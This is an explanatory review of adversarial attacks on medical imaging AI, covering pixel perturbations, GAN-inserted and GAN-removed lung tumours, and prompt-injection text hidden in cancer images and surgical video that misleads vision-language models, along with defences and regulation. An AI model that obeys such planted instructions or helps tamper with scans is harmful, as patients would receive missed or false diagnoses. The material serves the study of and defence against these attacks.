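AI assistance improves reading in many studies. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that AI has matched breast radiologists at detecting cancer in past screening images, and that radiologists performed better with AI support. The review of imaging tools reports that an AI assistant in pathology raised overall performance but also led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

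These studies measure how accurately people read images, not whether patients recover sooner or live longer. Five radiology societies say in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that recent studies cast doubt on whether a human and an AI will reliably catch each other's errors. The societies also mention the opposite bias, in which people reject advice because it comes from an algorithm.

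Average accuracy can improve despite serious errors on rare diseases. If the AI's suggestions were wrong for 2% of mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues would rate 78.5% correctly overall, compared with 79.7% if every suggestion were right. A trial could easily miss that difference, even though the radiologists would be wrong about four in five of the mammograms the AI misjudged.

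## Deliberate manipulation of medical images

People can sometimes profit from a wrong diagnosis. In *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples could plausibly move from the laboratory into real use in health care, because payments, prescriptions and drug approvals increasingly depend on software analysis of patient data.

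### Who would do it, and how they would reach the image

Some of the people with a motive to alter medical images already handle them, so they would not have to break into a computer. A dermatologist who earns a fee for each operation could alter the photograph of a harmless mole so that an insurer's classifier approves its removal. A company testing a cancer drug could alter the scans taken after treatment so that the tumours seem to have shrunk. An insurer could alter mildly abnormal eye images to avoid paying for surgery.

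Outsiders have other motives, and *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) lists blackmail, sabotaging research, murder, and frightening a political candidate into stepping down. An outsider first has to get access to the hospital's image archive or a computer connected to it. The archive is a server that receives scans from the machines and passes them to radiologists.

### Testing the fraud argument

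American clinics are paid according to the diagnoses and procedures they report, and fraud is common. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that fraud cost up to $272 billion in 2011, and the 2019 article gives $250 billion. Both figures come from the same 2014 journal article, so they are not independent. Many clinics upcode, meaning they bill for a more expensive service than they provided. A Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures.

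These frauds show that the motive is real, but they worked without fooling an image classifier. Altering an image to fool a classifier would bring in money only if the classifier's output decided the claim. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues reported that many insurers were beginning to ask for images and text as proof, but their example of a classifier that approves mole surgery was hypothetical. Their argument is strongest where doctors are paid for each service, as many are in the United States.

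The next premise is that borderline cases are hard to audit. If specialists disagree about a mole, an auditor can't prove from the altered photograph that the classifier was wrong. An auditor can prove it in a clear case, because the alteration doesn't visibly change the picture. This premise seems right, but it limits the fraud to doubtful cases. A clinic might also stand out in an insurer's statistics if nearly all its doubtful moles were classified as cancer.

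Medical images are also standardised. Hospital staff take X-rays in fixed positions with fixed exposures, whereas a false road sign has to work at many distances and in changing light. Someone who edits the file after the X-ray is taken faces no such variation. Medical images may even be easier targets than everyday photographs. The review *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023) describes tests on five medical datasets in which attacks needed smaller changes than on ImageNet pictures.

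The last premise, that medical models are alike, has mixed support. Developers often start from one of a few networks pretrained on ImageNet, so an attacker could practise on a similar one. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski describe an experiment by Shah and colleagues on eye images altered to fool one network. The images lowered a similar network's accuracy by 45%, but lowered the accuracy of a system built around individual lesions by only 0.6%. Attacks prepared on substitute networks mostly failed against production cars. None of the medical experiments below tested an approved diagnostic product, so it is unknown how often such attacks would succeed in hospitals.

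Outsiders can evidently get into hospital networks. In 2019 Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 medical image servers exposed to the internet. They also tested one hospital's defences with its permission. They installed a small device between a CT scanner and the network in 30 seconds, and the device intercepted an unencrypted scan of a dummy. Within ten minutes they also had the passwords of more than 27 staff members.

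Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) note in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* that ransomware and similar attacks on health care grew between 2010 and 2024 and now compromise millions of patient records a year. These intrusions are evidence that attackers can get into health care systems, but not that anyone wanted to change a diagnosis, since a criminal can demand a ransom for locked files without altering any scans.

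### Small changes to familiar scans

In 2018 Finlayson and colleagues trained three image classifiers, one each for eye damage from diabetes, collapsed lungs and melanoma. They attacked each classifier with PGD, using changes too small for a person to see, and with a visible patch that covered part of the image. For the black-box attacks, they prepared the changes on a separately trained network of the same design. The table gives accuracy, with average confidence in brackets.

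| Images | Eye | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% (90.4%) | 94.9% (96.1%) | 87.6% (94.1%) |
| PGD, white-box | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) | 0% (100%) |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% (90.9%) | 15.1% (92.6%) | 37.9% (92.0%) |
| Patch, white-box | 0.3% (99.2%) | 0% (98.8%) | 0% (99.7%) |
| Patch, black-box | 3.9% (97.5%) | 9.7% (83.3%) | 1.4% (97.6%) |
| Patch made from a real image | 78.5% (80.8%) | 92.1% (95.8%) | 67.5% (85.6%) |

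Under the white-box PGD attack, the classifiers were wrong about every image and more confident than they had been about the unaltered ones, so a confidence threshold would not have caught the errors. Each attack starts from a familiar image, so these overconfident errors don't come from overconfidence on outliers. The patch is a partial exception because it covers some of the image with a pattern that no patient has, though the rest is still an ordinary scan.

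PGD normally computes a new change for every image. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, looked for a single change that would work on most images. They tested seven network designs on three tasks and computed a separate change for each network. The table shows how many test images received a different label, as a range across the seven designs. The pixel limits are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

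| Task | Number of classes | Largest change to a pixel value | Labels changed | Labels changed by random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 7 | about 9/255 | 83–90% | 4–15% |
| Retinal scans | 4 | about 15/255 | 72–75% | 2–5% |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | about 10/255 | 49–80% | 2–7% |

The lower figures are worse than they look. The retinal test set had four equally common classes, so a classifier that gave every scan the same label would change about 75% of the labels. The chest X-rays were half normal and half pneumonia. After the attack, two of the networks called most of them normal, so they missed most of the pneumonia cases even though only about half the labels changed.

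When Hirano and colleagues altered images to produce a particular diagnosis, they succeeded more than 80% of the time, and retraining the networks on altered images helped in very few cases. A fraudster could reuse the same change on every new patient with almost no extra effort. But the researchers had full access to each network and its training images, which an outsider would first have to steal or imitate.

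### Adding and removing tumours

Mirsky and colleagues trained one image generator to add realistic tumours to CT scans of the lungs and another to replace tumours with healthy-looking tissue. Three radiologists, with two to seven years of experience, then read 80 scans without knowing that anyone had tampered with them. The researchers also tested software that had won a $1 million competition to detect lung cancer.

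| Scans | Radiologists' readings misled | Software misled |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with tumours added | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| 30 with tumours removed | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |

On the 20 untouched scans, the radiologists made one mistake in 60 readings and the software made none. Mirsky and colleagues report that the software still found cancer in four patients whose tumours they had removed from the scans, although they also write that the attack fooled the software completely.

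The radiologists then read 20 more scans after learning about the attack. It still succeeded for 60% of added tumours and 87% of removed ones according to the paper's introduction, or 70% and 90% according to its results section. Either way, the warning helped somewhat with added tumours and hardly at all with removed ones. The radiologists also mistook some real tumours for fakes. A cruder method, pasting in a tumour from another patient's scan, did not fool one radiologist, who recognised all ten fakes but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

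In this attack, the edited scan looks like a scan of someone with cancer, so software that reports cancer is correct about the image. The attack therefore doesn't rely on overconfidence on outliers or on a network's sensitivity to tiny changes. There is also no obvious reason for an OOD detector to reject the scan.

The trial was small, and half of the 80 scans appeared to show cancer, far more than a screening programme would see. The radiologists looked only for lung nodules. In practice, a doctor might compare the scan with an older one or order a biopsy. A biopsy would expose an added tumour as fake, but only by putting the patient through an invasive procedure. Removing a tumour from a scan is more dangerous because doctors have no reason to order further tests when the scan looks healthy.

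### Instructions hidden in the picture

Prompt injection, which uses written instructions to mislead a vision-language model, is a risk in medical diagnosis as well as in driving. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested it on 18 images of confirmed cancers, including CT scans, photographs of melanomas and microscope slides. They placed the instruction in the image itself, an earlier image or the accompanying text. The table shows how often each model failed to report the cancer.

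| Model | Missed without an attack | Missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint or tiny text worked about as well as large text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, so a person might not notice the attack. Faint text worked much less well against both Claude models. All 18 images showed cancer, so the experiment did not test whether an attacker could make a model report a cancer that was not there.

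Zhang and colleagues tested both directions, using video from inside patients' bodies. They gave four models 100 short clips and asked, for example, whether there was any bleeding or whether a surgical needle was still inside the patient. A false status message in the corner of the picture then contradicted the right answer. The table shows average accuracy.

| Model | No attack | Message in first frame only | Message in first half | Message throughout |
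|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 71% | 54% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 61% | 29% | 22% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 44% | 30% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 39% | 26% | 16% |

False messages could make the models miss bleeding or report bleeding that wasn't there. On ten clips without bleeding, Qwen's accuracy fell from 70% to 3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant and sometimes warned that the message did not match the video. Messages disguised as equipment readings were usually less effective than undisguised ones, but equally effective against GPT-o4-mini-high.

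These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist such attacks better. *When Background Matters* (2026) gives examples of misdirected diagnoses from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but selected examples don't show how often an attack succeeds. In all these experiments the scan or video is of a familiar kind. The model errs because it gives the text more weight than the images, which is a different weakness from overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs.

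### Could an attacker use an outlier?

There is very little direct evidence for outlier attacks on medical models. All the medical attacks described above start from a genuine image of the kind the model is meant to handle. The closest experiment, by Liang and colleagues, used an X-ray and a CT scan, but as outliers to attack networks that classify everyday objects.

Medical networks probably aren't immune to such attacks. They often share their designs with the networks that other researchers fooled with noise, logos and faces, and one skin classifier accepted nearly all the chest X-rays it was given, even without an attack. But that test didn't try to produce a particular label, as a fraudster would need to.

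Anyone who opens an outlier image can also see that it doesn't show a mole, so the attack is useful to a fraudster only where no person looks at the images. If no one checks, the fraudster could simply send a genuine photograph of another patient's melanoma, which the classifier would label correctly.

### No documented case, and easier ways to cheat

In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that sophisticated adversarial attacks had "yet to be found" in health care. In July 2026 Zhang and colleagues still found little evidence of how common prompt injection is in practice. None of the studies discussed here documents anyone actually altering a medical image to mislead a diagnostic program. Such a case could go unnoticed, because the changes can be invisible and few hospitals seem to check for them. A simpler possible explanation for the lack of known cases is that there are easier ways to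 cheat.

Finlayson and colleagues expect fraudsters to begin by submitting other patients' images. Insurers could counter this by checking that each image belongs to the patient, since X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. A fraudster would need to alter the right patient's image only if insurers made this check, and changing the billing code is easier than either kind of image fraud.

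An intruder in a hospital network could also change the written report rather than the scan, which takes no machine learning and might require only a stolen password. But a doctor who doubts a forged report can check it against the scan. The main advantage of altering the scan is that the doctor will find the false tumour there too. Tampering with scans therefore makes most sense for an attacker who expects the diagnosis to be challenged, as in a large insurance claim or an attack on a prominent person.

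### Signatures, input checks and second readers

Mirsky and colleagues consider a digital signature the best way to detect tampering. The scanner computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs it with a secret key. Any later change to the image makes the signature invalid. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, already supports signatures, but in 2019 the researchers had not seen a hospital archive use them. Finlayson and colleagues propose storing a hash of each image when it is captured, so that investigators can compare it with the file the algorithm received.

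A signature proves only that the file has not changed since the scanner signed it. The table compares this protection with having a doctor read the image without seeing the program's answer. Some entries are inferences rather than test results.

| Manipulation | Signature made at capture | Doctor reading unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible pixel changes after capture | Exposes it | Probably reads the scan correctly |
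| Tumour added or removed after capture | Exposes it | Usually misled |
| Text added after capture | Exposes it | Probably reads the scan correctly, but may miss faint text |
| Patch on the camera lens | Does not expose it | Would probably notice |
| Another patient's image | Exposes it only if the signature also covers identity | Reads the scan correctly, for the wrong patient |

Encryption and access control make image files harder to reach, but they are less common than one might expect. A software company with more than 2,000 installations told Mirsky and colleagues that its client hospitals did not encrypt traffic inside their image networks, partly because old equipment could not handle it. Neither measure stops a clinic from altering its own images before sending them to an insurer.

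Input checks look for signs of tampering in the image. Zhang and colleagues suggest scanning video for embedded text before it reaches the model. But medical images often contain legitimate text, such as measurements, so a program can't reject every image with writing on it. Wagner and colleagues' detector also did poorly at identifying breast ultrasound images with written notes. Methods that identify a camera by its noise pattern may not work on scans either. One such method, used unmodified, did not work on the altered CT scans because the way a CT scanner computes images changes the noise.

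A second program that checks the first may make the same mistake. Clusmann and colleagues had another copy of the model supervise the first and look for malicious content, but this did not solve the problem for three of the four models. Instructing Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ethically did reduce the success rate of attacks on it, from 64.8% to 27.8%.

Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, measured how often two different kinds of program fail together. Both programs classified skin photographs as showing cancer or not. The first found five similar photographs in a labelled collection and took the majority diagnosis. The second, a vision-language model, was given the photograph and these matches and produced its own answer. They added misleading text to 344 photographs and checked whether disagreement between the programs revealed the errors.

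Two wrong answers must agree when only two answers are possible. When the system cropped the photograph to the lesion before searching for matches, at least one part was wrong in about 77 of every 100 cases. Both were wrong in 55 of these, so comparing their answers would have flagged only the other 22, or 29% of the faulty cases. When the system searched with the whole photograph, the text shrank too much for the first part to read reliably, and the comparison flagged 57% of the faulty cases. The two parts failed together because both depended on the same altered picture.

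A doctor who reads a scan without the program's help is a good check against invisible pixel changes, because they don't affect what the doctor sees. But a doctor who has already seen the program's wrong answer may follow it. If an attacker has added a realistic false tumour, even a doctor who reads the scan independently needs other evidence, such as a repeat scan, an earlier scan or a tissue sample.

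### Duties under FDA guidance and the EU AI Act

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including diagnostic software. Since March 2023, federal law has required new applications for devices that can connect to the internet to show how the manufacturer will keep the device secure and deal with vulnerabilities found later. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, explains what the agency expects, including controls that protect data integrity. A separate draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, lists inputs crafted to deceive a model among the threats manufacturers should consider.

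These rules apply to manufacturers and do not require hospitals to check signatures on their scans. The fraud argument concerns classifiers that insurers use only to approve payments, and these may not count as medical devices.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is more explicit. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level. Where appropriate, their security measures must address inputs designed to make a model err, which the Act calls adversarial examples. Diagnostic software generally counts as high-risk if the EU's medical device rules require an outside body to assess it.

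As of December 2026, this duty does not yet apply to medical devices, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed it by a year, to 2 August 2028. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to manage information security risks and to specify the protection against unauthorised access that their software needs. Article 15 sets no minimum score against a particular attack, so what it requires in practice will depend largely on the technical standards that regulators and manufacturers use to interpret it.
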